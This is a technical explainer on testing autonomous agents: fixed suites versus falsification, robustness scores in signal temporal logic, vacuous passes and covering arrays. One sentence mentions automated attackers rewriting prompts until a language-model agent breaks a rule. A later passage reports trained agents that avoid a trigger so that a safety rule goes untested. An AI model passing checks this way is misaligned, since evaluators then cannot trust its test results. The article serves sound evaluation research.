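# Fixed test suites and adversarial falsification in the evaluation of autonomous AI agents

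## Two ways to test an agent, and the questions each can answer

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions in some environment. Examples include a driving controller, a robot policy trained by trial and error, and a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. People usually test such a system before relying on it, and they have two broad ways to do so. The tester can write a fixed test suite, which is a list of situations chosen in advance, and run the agent in each one. Or the tester can use the result of each run to choose the next situation, and continue until the agent does something it must not do. Engineers call this second method falsification because it tries to show that the claim "this agent always meets its requirement" is false.

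A small example, often used in falsification research, shows the difference. The agent is the automatic transmission of a simulated car, which chooses among four gears. The requirement is that the car's speed must not exceed 120 units during the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) starts the car at rest and has the tester control the pedals. The tester describes a whole drive with ten numbers: the throttle (0 to 100) at seven moments spread evenly over 50 seconds, and the brake (0 to 325) at three. A smooth curve fills in the pedal positions in between.

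A fixed suite might consist of ten such profiles, including a gentle start, a stop-and-go crawl, a hard start followed by hard braking, and one meant to be demanding, with full throttle at the first three moments, none after that, and no brake. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran the demanding profile, the speed peaked at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and exceeded 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applied, so the car passed. If the other nine profiles are milder and the car passes those too, the tester records ten passes out of ten.

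A search can start from the same demanding profile. This time the tester records the margin, usually called robustness, as well as the pass. The margin is only about 0.4, so a neighbouring profile is worth trying. In the first profile, the throttle begins to close after the third moment, at about 17 seconds, so the obvious change is to hold it open. With full throttle at all seven moments, the car reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second. The margin is now about −0.2, which means the car has violated its requirement, so the search stops.

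The example is a little unfair to the fixed suite, since anyone who has driven a car would have put flat-out acceleration on the list. A language model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used to propose profiles also produced it on the first attempt. Another requirement for the same car model is that if the engine stays below 3000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, a tester has to get the car moving fast almost immediately while keeping the engine speed low, and it is much less clear which ten numbers would do that.

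### The basic terms

A *situation* is everything the tester sets for one run, here the starting state and the ten pedal numbers. A *run* is one execution of the agent in one situation. Testers measure their budgets in runs because each run requires a simulation or, in the physical world, a vehicle and somebody to supervise it. A *trace* is the record of a run over time, here the speed, engine speed and gear over 50 seconds. A *requirement* is a precise statement of what every trace must satisfy, and a *counterexample* is a situation whose run breaks it.

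When a search finds one counterexample, there are usually others. The speed requirement covers only the first 20 seconds, so the throttle settings at the last two moments, at about 42 and 50 seconds, cannot affect whether it is met. The flat-out profile fails whatever the tester sets them to. The *failure region* is the set of all situations in which the agent fails, and the profile the search found is one point in it.

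The size of that region does not determine how often anyone ends up in it. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure when situations come from a stated distribution, so it depends on both the agent and the distribution. If the tester draws every pedal setting evenly from its range, the chance that the first three throttle settings all land in the top tenth is one in a thousand, even before considering the brake. A distribution built from recordings of drivers joining a motorway would make such settings far more likely, so the failure rate would be quite different even though the car and its failure region were the same. Drawing situations independently from such a distribution is *random sampling*, the baseline for both of the other methods.

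In symbols, let x be a situation, f(x) the trace that results, and ψ the set of traces that satisfy the requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, then define falsification as finding

x such that f(x) ∉ ψ,

and the failure rate as

P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the stated distribution of x. That distribution appears in the definition of the failure rate and is absent from the definition of falsification. Much of the confusion about what tests prove comes from overlooking this.

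### What the tester sets, and what is chance

The transmission model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) notes this for a version of the model with only a throttle. An input profile that breaks the requirement once will therefore break it every time.

For most agents of interest, the result of a run depends partly on chance. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) write this result as C = c(x, Z), where x is the initial condition, which the tester picks, and Z is all the randomness in the agent and its environment, which the tester can neither observe nor control. C is 1 if the run ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. In their driving experiments, x is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a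 wall. In their experiments with a simulated humanoid, x is the standing pose in which it starts and a failure is a fall.

When the outcome also depends on Z, each situation x has a probability of failure, f*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1), instead of a fixed verdict, so a situation that passes once may fail on the next run. The failure region becomes the set of situations where f* is above zero, or above whatever level the tester cares about. The failure rate is the average of f* over the distribution of situations. The same applies to a language-model agent that samples its words at random, since it can behave differently on two runs even if the tester fixes the task, the files and the replies from the tools.

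The tester partly decides where the line falls between x and Z. In a simulator, fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes chance part of what the tester sets. Corso and colleagues let an adversary choose disturbances at every time step, so x is a whole sequence. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, prefer to set the entire environment at the start. A car's sensor readings depend on where it has already driven, so nobody can write down a realistic stream of them in advance.

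Controlling more of the run lets a tester search more situations, but the search may then find failures that don't matter. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) treats the surrounding cars and pedestrians as adversaries under the tester's control, and illustrates this problem with a chase on a grid. If the pursuer may jump straight onto the other player's square, it wins at once and the tester learns nothing about the player. On a highway, the equivalent would be a leading car that suddenly travels backwards. The value of a counterexample therefore depends on the rules that allowed its situation, so Qin and colleagues specify constraints on the adversaries as carefully as the requirement on the agent.

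### Three questions that get confused

Evaluators want to know whether an agent can fail at all, how often it will fail in use, and whether it is worse than the last version. These questions call for different tests.

Falsification suits the question of whether a failure exists. One counterexample is enough to show that it does, however strange the route that led there, provided the rules allow the situation. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2007), in *Hybrid Systems*, describe methods of this kind as able to find unsafe behaviour where it exists, but unable to determine that a system is safe. A tester may reasonably feel more confident after a long search finds nothing, but the search does not prove the system safe.

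A result in Uesato and colleagues' paper shows how different searching for failures is from measuring how often they occur. If a tester knew f*(x), the probability of failure in each situation x, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly in the situation where that probability is highest. Doing so would not help the tester learn how common failures are.

The natural way to measure how often an agent fails is to run it in situations sampled at random from its conditions of use and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Uesato and colleagues describe a company for which one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without fault. That company should keep the car off the road if it fails more than once per 100 million miles. Few people would doubt that some fatal situation exists for the car, as it does for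 every human driver, but finding one would not help the company decide, because the decision depends on how often the car fails.

Neither test of the transmission yields a failure rate. The suite gave no failures in ten runs, but nobody drew those ten profiles from a distribution, so 0 out of 10 does not estimate how often the transmission fails. The search gave one failure in two runs, which does not imply a failure rate of 50%. A guided search can contribute to an estimate only if the tester chooses situations at random with known probabilities, then corrects for how much more often the search visited each kind of situation than ordinary use would. Corso and colleagues also describe a task between showing that a failure exists and estimating how often failures occur. The task is to find the most likely failure, which is the situation with the highest probability in the environment among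 all those that break the requirement. This still produces a single situation, but one that should concern an engineer more than other failures because it is more likely to occur.

A fixed suite is well suited to testing whether an agent has got worse. The tester runs the old gear controller and the new one on the same ten profiles and compares the results profile by profile. Because the profiles are the same, any difference comes from the change to the agent or from chance within the runs. Two separate searches don't allow this comparison. If a search took 40 runs to break the old version and 12 to break the new one, the new version may be worse, or the second search may have found a failure sooner by chance.

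Replaying the old counterexample does not help much either. Qin and colleagues object that in ordinary falsification a counterexample is a fixed sequence of moves, so any change in the agent or its surroundings means running the search again. In their grid chase, three steps up and two to the left trap the fleeing player in a corner. If the player can move two squares at a time, the same five steps will almost certainly fail. So when a stored counterexample stops working on a new version, the developers may have fixed the fault, or a different sequence of moves may now expose it.

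A new version can also be "worse" in the sense that it passes every test on the list but fails more often in use. To detect this, the tester needs an estimate of the failure rate for each version. A list that the tester drew at random from the conditions of use and then froze can serve both purposes, at least when it is new. Many test sets in machine learning have this form. A list that experts composed by hand does not, however sensible its contents, so a pass rate of 98% on it can't be read directly as a failure rate of 2%.

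### Where the two methods come from

Control engineers turned to falsification because proof had disappointed them. They wanted to verify hybrid systems, in which software switches between modes while physical quantities such as speed change continuously, but Plaku and colleagues noted in 2007 that a general procedure for deciding safety exists only where the continuous part is very simple. Plaku and colleagues proposed looking for violations instead, using a method borrowed from robot motion planning, and tried it on a simulated car whose dynamics changed with the terrain. In 2010 Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, described a random walk over a system's inputs that favours runs with a smaller margin. Abbas and colleagues extended that work, and one of their examples was the automatic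 transmission, a slightly modified demonstration model from the software company MathWorks. Although the model has only 69 blocks, they judged it too complex for the formal analysis tools of the day. Researchers have used it ever since. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list the 120-unit speed limit among the requirements in a yearly competition for falsification tools whose reports go back to 2017.

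The method then moved to learned controllers and driving. The competition now includes neural networks that control a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. Corso and colleagues survey applications to autonomous vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification alongside formal methods and the estimation of failure rates. One of the eight tools in the 2026 competition uses a language model to propose the next input, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do. Language models are also the agents under test, when an automated attacker repeatedly rewrites a prompt or a tool's reply until the agent breaks a rule.

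Machine learning researchers mostly used a different method. Uesato and colleagues (2018) describe the standard approach as estimating average performance from independent samples, often a test set. This works well when no single mistake matters much. The main exception was research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong, but most of that work concerned small changes to images, not agents that act over time. Falsification researchers also use fixed lists. Their competition runs on a standing set of models and requirements, and in 2026 Khandait and colleagues could reprint one tool's results from the year before because the benchmark had not changed.

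## Writing the requirement so that each run gets a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for building requirements from quantities, limits on them and stretches of time, as in "The speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds." Falsification tools commonly take their requirements in STL. Once a tester has written a requirement this way, a program can check any trace against it and compute the margin, or robustness, that guided the search over the car's pedals.

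### The language

The smallest STL formula is an atom, which compares a signal with a threshold, as in speed ≤ 120. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine formulas in the usual way, and "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B". Three more operators deal with time. Each has a window [a,b], in seconds counted from the moment at which the tester evaluates the formula:

- always[a,b] A: A holds at every moment in the window.
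- eventually[a,b] A: A holds at some moment in the window.
- A until[a,b] B: B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds from the start up to that moment.

The speed limit becomes always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). Research papers usually write G or □ for always, F or ◇ for eventually, and U for until.

"Until" is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a car must stay below 30 until it leaves some roadworks, and must leave them between 10 and 20 seconds into the run. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) point out in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* that the first condition applies from the moment of evaluation, which may be outside the 10-to-20-second window. So a car that reaches 33 at the fourth second breaks the requirement, even though the window opens only at the tenth.

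### From a verdict to a number

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals under one rule: if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals obey the rule, but one of them only barely, and a little added noise makes it fail. A yes-or-no check treats the two alike. Fainekos and Pappas instead score each atom by the distance between the signal and the edge of the permitted range, then combine the scores by rules that mirror the logic. With ρ(A, t) for the score of formula A at time t, the rules for STL are:

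| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed(t), and likewise for other atoms |
| not A | −ρ(A, t) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t) |
| always[a,b] A | infimum of ρ(A, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] A | supremum of ρ(A, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| A until[a,b] B | supremum, for t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(B, t′) and the infimum of ρ(A, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

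For a trace recorded at separate moments, the infimum and supremum are the smallest and largest values in the window. "And" fails if any part fails, so its score is the lowest of its parts' scores. "Always" acts as an "and" across every moment in the window, and "eventually" acts as an "or". *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the maximum for "or" as a separate rule, though it follows from the rules for "not" and "and".

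The score for "A until B" is the largest value found over all moments t′ at which B might end the wait. The value at each t′ is the smaller of B's score at t′ and A's lowest score on the way there. For the car in the roadworks, A's lowest score on the way to any t′ in the window is 30 − 33 = −3, so the car's overall score cannot be higher than −3.

A positive score means that the trace meets the requirement, and a negative score means that it does not. This holds because every formula is built from atoms by rules that keep the sign matched to the truth value. An atom scores above zero only when the signal is on the permitted side of the threshold. Negation reverses both the truth value and the sign. The smaller of two scores is positive only if both are, and the larger is positive only if at least one is. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this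 match between sign and truth as a theorem for STL, and *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proves it for a related logic by the same step-by-step argument.

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) notes that a score of exactly zero doesn't show whether a run met the requirement. For example, a car that peaks at exactly 120 scores zero under both "at most 120", which it meets, and "below 120", which it breaks.

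The size of the score matters too. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a trace passes with score ε, every other trace that stays within ε of it at all times also passes. This guarantee applies to traces and doesn't extend to the situations that produce them, so a speed margin of 0.4 alone isn't enough to work out how far a pedal has to move to use up that margin. A simulator that records the trace only at intervals can also miss a brief spike between recordings, so a passing score on the samples doesn't by itself guarantee that the continuous signal passes. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions on how much a signal may change between recordings for the sampled score to determine whether the continuous signal passes.

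### The transmission and a pedestrian

For the transmission, the atom scores 120 minus the speed at each moment, and "always" takes the smallest value in the window, so a run scores 120 minus its peak speed in the first 20 seconds. The near miss peaks at 119.6 and scores about +0.4, while the flat-out run peaks at 120.2 and scores about −0.2. A pass/fail record would show the near miss as a pass, just like a run in which the car never moves, which scores 120. A tester with only that record would have no reason to look for failures near the first of these passing runs rather than the second.

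Nested requirements take more work. Suppose that whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres of a car, the car's speed must fall below 2 metres per second within 3 seconds. For a run recorded once a second for 8 seconds, the formula is

always[0,5] (if distance < 10 then eventually[0,3] (speed < 2)).

"If … then …" means the same as "not … or …", so the score at each second is the larger of distance − 10 and the highest value of 2 − speed over the next 3 seconds.

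| Second | Distance | Speed | Distance − 10 | 2 − speed | Best 2 − speed in next 3 s | Score at this second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 4 | 7 | −2 | −1 | 7 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | −6 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | −7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | | 1 | | |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | | −1 | | |
| 8 | 9 | 4 | | −2 | | |

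"Always" takes the smallest number in the last column, so the run passes with a score of 0.5. That number is in the row for second 2, when the pedestrian first comes within range, but it comes from the car's speed of 1.5 at second 5, the last moment at which the car could meet its deadline. A slightly different speed at second 2 would not change the score. If the speed at second 5 had been 1.4, the score would have been 0.6. If it had been 2.4, the score would have been −0.4, and the run would have failed even though the car slowed to 1 a second later.

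Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the moment in the trace that determines the final score the critical time point. A program finds it by working backward from the final score through the rules that produced it. At each minimum or maximum, the program follows the branch that supplied the value, until it reaches a single moment. The researchers then give that moment and its signal values to the language model that proposes the next input.

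The outer window stops at second 5 because the recording stops at second 8. Fainekos and Pappas cut every window off at the end of the signal. If the tester had extended "always" to second 8, the last rows would have had only a second or two of data to check for a slow car, and the score would have dropped to −1. The tester would have recorded a failure for a car that still had time to brake. The "or" in this formula also compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit, so a signal with large values can mask one with small values.

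### How strict to make the requirement

The pedestrian formula does not mention collisions, so a car that hit the pedestrian at second 4 and then slowed in time would pass. A tester who cares about collisions has to add another requirement. It could be that the distance always stays above zero, though a larger minimum is often better.

Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example*, tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control as it followed another car. They could have required only that the gap stay above zero. Instead they required it to stay above the smallest distance from which the following car could still stop if the leader braked at once. That distance is

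v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the following car and the leader, r is a response time of 0.1 seconds, a is the following car's greatest acceleration (3 metres per second squared), and b and c are the rates at which the follower and the leader brake (2.5 and 3). With both cars at 30 metres per second, it comes to about 37 metres.

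Ramezani and colleagues report that this stricter requirement made falsification significantly easier. The drawback is that a counterexample may be only a situation in which a crash would follow if the leader braked hard, and the tester should report it as such. In one of their runs, the leader accelerated and then braked, and the car broke the stricter requirement and then crashed at about 22 seconds.

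A threshold can also be too strict to be useful. The cruise controller aims for a gap of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, which is 52 metres at the same speed. Ramezani and colleagues rejected this target as a requirement because any braking by the leader brings the gap below it, however well the controller behaves.

The length of a time window can also change the result. A slightly longer window would have turned the near miss on the transmission into a counterexample. The car that slowed to 2.4 metres per second at second 5 and to 1 at second 6 would have passed if the requirement had allowed 4 seconds. Neither change affects what the agent did, so the tester should have a reason for each number before seeing any results.

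### Other ways to compute the score

Because the standard score keeps only the worst moment, it can't distinguish a run that came close to failing once from a run that came equally close twice. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019), Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues tried an additive score that counts both near-failures. If two conditions hold with margins x and y, the score for "both hold" is 1/(1/x + 1/y). Margins of 3 and 1 give 0.75, and if the 3 falls to 2, the score falls to about 0.67, whereas the standard score, which is the minimum, stays at 1. If both conditions fail, the additive score sums the violations. Over a time window, a car that is 1 over the limit for ten seconds scores ten times worse than one that is 1 over for one second.

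The additive score can also mislead, because a run that comes very close to failing can score better than one that never comes as close if its margins are large the rest of the time. Scoring by the minimum margin ranks these two runs correctly.

Ramezani and colleagues compared the minimum with an average. Their alternative score is the mean margin over the window when the requirement holds, and the ordinary score otherwise. They ran the cruise controller in 400 situations, combining 20 values for the leader's first acceleration with 20 for its second. When the leader accelerated hard and then hardly braked, the gap was smallest at time zero, before the tester's choices could have any effect. These runs all had the same minimum score, so a search that started among them would have had no differences in score to guide it. The average still varied because the cars drew apart at different rates.

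Neither the minimum nor the additive score is better in general. Eddeland and colleagues tested both on four simulated systems, with up to 1,000 runs per search, alongside a third score that was constant at 100 for every pass and −100 for every failure. The additive score did better on some requirements and the minimum on others, and for several requirements the constant score worked as well as one of the two. They built one system so that the margin grows as the inputs approach the failing region. On that system, the minimum and additive scores both led the search away from the failure, and the constant score did best.

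The choice of score affects only the search, because a run that passes under one of these scores passes under all of them. If the search stops at the first violation, the score doesn't have to measure how bad the violation was. Peltomäki and Porres rescale the score to between 0 and 1 and give every violation a 0.

The wording of a formula can also change the score. Eddeland and colleagues give two logically equivalent ways to write a requirement with two cases: "(P and A) or (not P and B)" and "(if P then A) and (if not P then B)". Let P be "the gear is third or lower", A "the speed is below 50" and B "the speed is below 200". A car in second gear at 47 passes under both formulas, but by the rules above it scores 1 under the "or" formula, the distance from second gear to third, and 3 under the "if" formula, which is how far the speed is below 50. A search that lowers the "or" score would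 therefore start by changing the gear, which can't break the requirement by itself.

### Formulas from engineers' own checks

Few engineers write temporal logic. At the carmaker Volvo, test engineers build their checks as block diagrams in Simulink, a modelling program, and each check outputs 1 or 0 at every moment of a simulation. That output depends on the run so far, whereas an STL formula is evaluated forward from the start of the run, but the check's final output can match the formula's value at time zero. Eddeland and colleagues used this correspondence to translate the checks into STL automatically. They converted 58 requirements for a model of an electric car's motor and 36 for a model of its battery, and Volvo began running falsification on both models continuously. They have no formal proof that the translation is correct, but the formulas and diagrams gave the same results in their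 falsification runs.

Translating a diagram literally can produce a very long formula. A diagram that checks engine speed every hundredth of a second for 10 seconds becomes a formula with 1,001 "and"s and more than 31,000 characters, where a person would write a single "always". Eddeland and colleagues therefore supply templates for common patterns. When a loop in the diagram fits no template, they treat the output of that part as another signal. The verdict is still right, but a signal that is only ever 0 or 1 doesn't show how close a run came to failing, which is the information the translation was meant to give the search.

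Writing formulas by hand has its own dangers, even for people with training. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed v must rise above 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and then remain there for another 20. One participant with a background in formal logic wrote

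eventually[0,30] (if v > 100 then always[0,20] (v > 100)).

No car can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if … then" statement is trivially true at that moment. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it stays above 100 for the first 20 seconds, which also satisfies the formula. The participant needed "and" where the formula has "if … then".

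Dokhanchi and colleagues also ran an automatic checker on 87 formulas that 30 people produced with a graphical tool. Five formulas were always true or always false, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that made no difference. The other 68 passed, but this kind of checker cannot detect a sound formula that doesn't mean what its author intended.

### Passing because the trigger never occurs

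A run can satisfy a correct formula without testing the behaviour that the formula requires. If the pedestrian stays 40 metres away for the whole run, the car meets the braking requirement with a score of at least 30, even if its brakes don't work. Logicians say that such a run satisfies the requirement vacuously.

The condition that triggers a requirement can be missing from nearly every run in a test. Dokhanchi and colleagues searched for violations of four requirements on the automatic transmission. One of them forbids shifting from second gear to first and back to second within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of 2,000 runs the car never shifted from second to first, so only 11 runs tested the rule. For two of the other requirements the trigger was missing in 1,994 and 1,996 of 2,000 runs, and for the last it was missing in 97 of 307.

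The requirement with 1,996 empty runs also has a formula that doesn't match its wording. In words, the speed must exceed 80 within 10 seconds, and the engine speed must stay below 4,500 from then on. The published formula has the form "eventually (if … then …)", which is the same mistake the participant made. Any run in which the speed is below 80 at some moment in the first 10 seconds satisfies the formula, including every run that starts from rest.

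To detect empty passes, Dokhanchi and colleagues generate a second formula stating that the trigger never occurs when it could matter. A run that satisfies this formula has not tested the requirement. The check needs no extra simulation, so a tester can report how many of the passing runs contained the trigger.

The ordinary score sometimes helps a search reach the trigger. A pedestrian at 30 metres gives a lower score than one at 40, so a search that minimises the score tends to bring the pedestrian closer. A gear change offers less help because the car is either in second gear or not.

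Agents can also learn to avoid a trigger on their own. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) studied agents trained by trial and error in small grid worlds. In one, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and if it steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. Two eight-move routes reach the goal safely and satisfy the formula. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. When the training reward depended only on satisfying the formula, 44 of 50 agents left the reset rule untested more often than comparable agents did. In a taxi game, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have required it to return for maintenance.

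If a car passes a test by keeping well away from pedestrians, the pass is not evidence of how it brakes when one steps out in front of it, though avoiding the trigger may be perfectly good behaviour. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger. For the taxi, this could mean starting the run with the maintenance warning already on.

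## Designing a fixed test suite: which situations to include

A tester who forces a trigger, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, still has to choose the other conditions of the run. The pedestrian can step out by day or at night, on a wet or dry road, and a car that stops in time in one situation may not in another. Nobody can run every situation, so designing a fixed suite means choosing a small number of them and knowing which failures passing every test would rule out.

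### Factors and levels

Statisticians describe a situation by its factors, which are the things the tester can vary, and their levels, which are the values each factor may take. For a car that must brake for pedestrians, a tester might choose ten factors with two levels each. It is day or night, and the road is dry or wet. The pedestrian walks or runs, comes from the left or the right, wears bright or dark clothes, and is in plain view or steps out from behind a van. The car is travelling at 30 or 50 kilometres per hour, on level ground or downhill, with a clean or a dirty camera, and with or without another car close behind. Together these make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations.

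In *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out that this approach requires the tester to know which factors matter and to reduce continuous quantities such as speed to a few values. Any of the designs below can miss a failure that depends on an unlisted factor or that occurs only at an untested value, such as 41 kilometres per hour.

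One way to find the factors is to start from the hazards. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on. For each physical limit, such as the grip of the tyres, they asked how the car could exceed it, which measurement would show this, which control decision would cause it, and which condition would make that decision more likely. They used these conditions as the factors. For example, steering is more likely to exceed the tyres' grip on a slippery road, so they included weather.

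Chandra Shekar and colleagues settled on six factors. Four were the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre starts, the reverse speed at which the car begins to turn, and the heading at which it begins to counter-steer. They included the other two, the time of day and how long the recording continues afterwards, to check the test set-up, because neither should have made a difference. The controller's success rate was nearly the same by day (16.8%) and at night (17.0%), as they had hoped.

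Test conditions can differ in more ways than their names suggest. The controller succeeded in 4.9% of runs in fog, against 20.1% in clear weather. But in the fog runs the car was already rolling at about half a metre per second when the manoeuvre began, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fog from that of a rolling start.

### Full grids and covering arrays

A full grid contains every combination of the factors' levels. The 400 cruise-control runs by Ramezani and colleagues were a full grid of two factors with 20 levels each. If runs are deterministic, passing every run in a full grid proves that the agent doesn't fail at any of the grid's points. But full grids can require too many runs, because the number of runs is the product of the numbers of levels.

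A covering array leaves out most of the full combinations of factor levels, but for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears in at least one run. The number t is the array's strength. Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *MaLT*, give an array of strength two for four on/off factors, shown here with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
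| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In any two columns, all four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) appear somewhere. The full grid would take 16 runs.

The saving grows with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a 13-run array of strength three for ten on/off factors. Ten factors contain 120 sets of three, each with eight possible settings, which makes 960 triples to cover. So few runs can cover them all because each run covers 120 triples at once.

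Suppose the car always fails to brake in time when it is dark, the road is wet and the pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The 13-run array is certain to include that combination. A run drawn at random includes it with probability 1/8, so at least one of 13 random runs includes it with probability 1 − (7/8)¹³, or about 82%.

If the failure needs six particular settings, the array isn't guaranteed to include it. Six on/off factors have 64 combinations, and 13 runs can contain at most 13 of them. Thirteen random runs include the failing combination with probability 1 − (63/64)¹³, about 18.5%. The tester can make the array at least as likely to include it by tossing a coin for each factor to decide which setting is coded as 0. Every triple still appears, and any given combination of six settings now appears with probability 12/64 or 13/64, about 19% or 20%.

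Guaranteeing coverage of larger combinations of factors takes more runs. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest known arrays for ten on/off factors. The NIST guide gives the sizes of the arrays its own software produces and the number of random runs that covered the same combinations.

| Factors covered together | Smallest array known in 2010 | Array from NIST's software | Random runs for the same coverage |
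|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 61 |
| 4 | 24 | 42 | 150 |
| 5 | 56 | | |
| 6 | 116 | | |

So 13 is one more than the minimum for triples. Finding the smallest arrays is a hard mathematical problem, and practical tools produce larger ones. The 116 runs for six factors are still only about a ninth of the full grid.

The size of an array that covers all combinations of t factors is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, for n factors with v levels each. Adding levels therefore increases the size much more than adding factors does. The NIST guide gives the example of a smartphone with nine settings of three to five levels each, which have 172,800 combinations. An array takes 29 runs to cover all pairs, 137 to cover all triples and 9,168 to cover all combinations of six settings.

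The guarantee assumes that runs are deterministic and that every run containing the bad combination fails. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), part of the manual for a statistics program, describes this as the usual setting, in which repeating runs is a waste. Many agents don't behave like this. If the car fails in only 30% of the runs with the bad combination, an array that includes it once has a 30% chance of revealing the failure. Running the whole 13-run array nine times, for a total of 117 runs, would raise that to at least 96%.

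Testers can't just delete the runs that contain impossible combinations, because those runs may also be the only ones to cover something else. In one of NIST's examples, removing a run because Internet Explorer isn't available on Linux also removes the only test of Linux with the newer internet protocol, IPv6. Good tools accept a list of forbidden combinations and build an array that avoids them. *Formal analysis of the probability of interaction fault detection using random testing* (2012) proves that random testing can do arbitrarily worse than a covering array when some combinations are forbidden. Without such restrictions, random testing approaches the array's effectiveness as the number of factors grows. It also has some chance of finding a failure that involves any number of factors, even when the tester can't run the whole array.

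A failed run in an array doesn't immediately show which combination caused the failure. If only run 2 fails in the small array above, the tester can rule out every pair that also appears in a passing run. A and B are both on in run 3, so that pair alone can't be the cause. The three remaining pairs are D off with A on, D off with B on, and D off with C on. Ji and colleagues assign probabilities to the remaining candidates and propose using them to choose the next run, which means the suite is no longer fixed.

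### How many factors a failure involves

An array of strength three is worth using if few failures depend on more than three factors. NIST began studying this in 1999 by examining failures in existing software. In a distributed database at NASA, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. The other applications NIST studied, including medical devices, a browser and a server, showed a similar pattern, and none had a failure that required more than six values.

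NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls a test of all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason" and says there is no guarantee of finding every defect. The evidence is also limited because failure records include only failures that somebody noticed, and a failure that needs eight conditions at once will rarely occur.

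The pattern that most failures involve few factors may not carry over to learned agents. Failures in ordinary programs often depend on a few conditions because programmers write branches with a few conditions, such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300". A neural network has no such branches. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) add in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that a learned model's behaviour depends on how often a combination appeared in its training data, which a simple count of covered combinations leaves out. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes the pattern as an assumption of the method.

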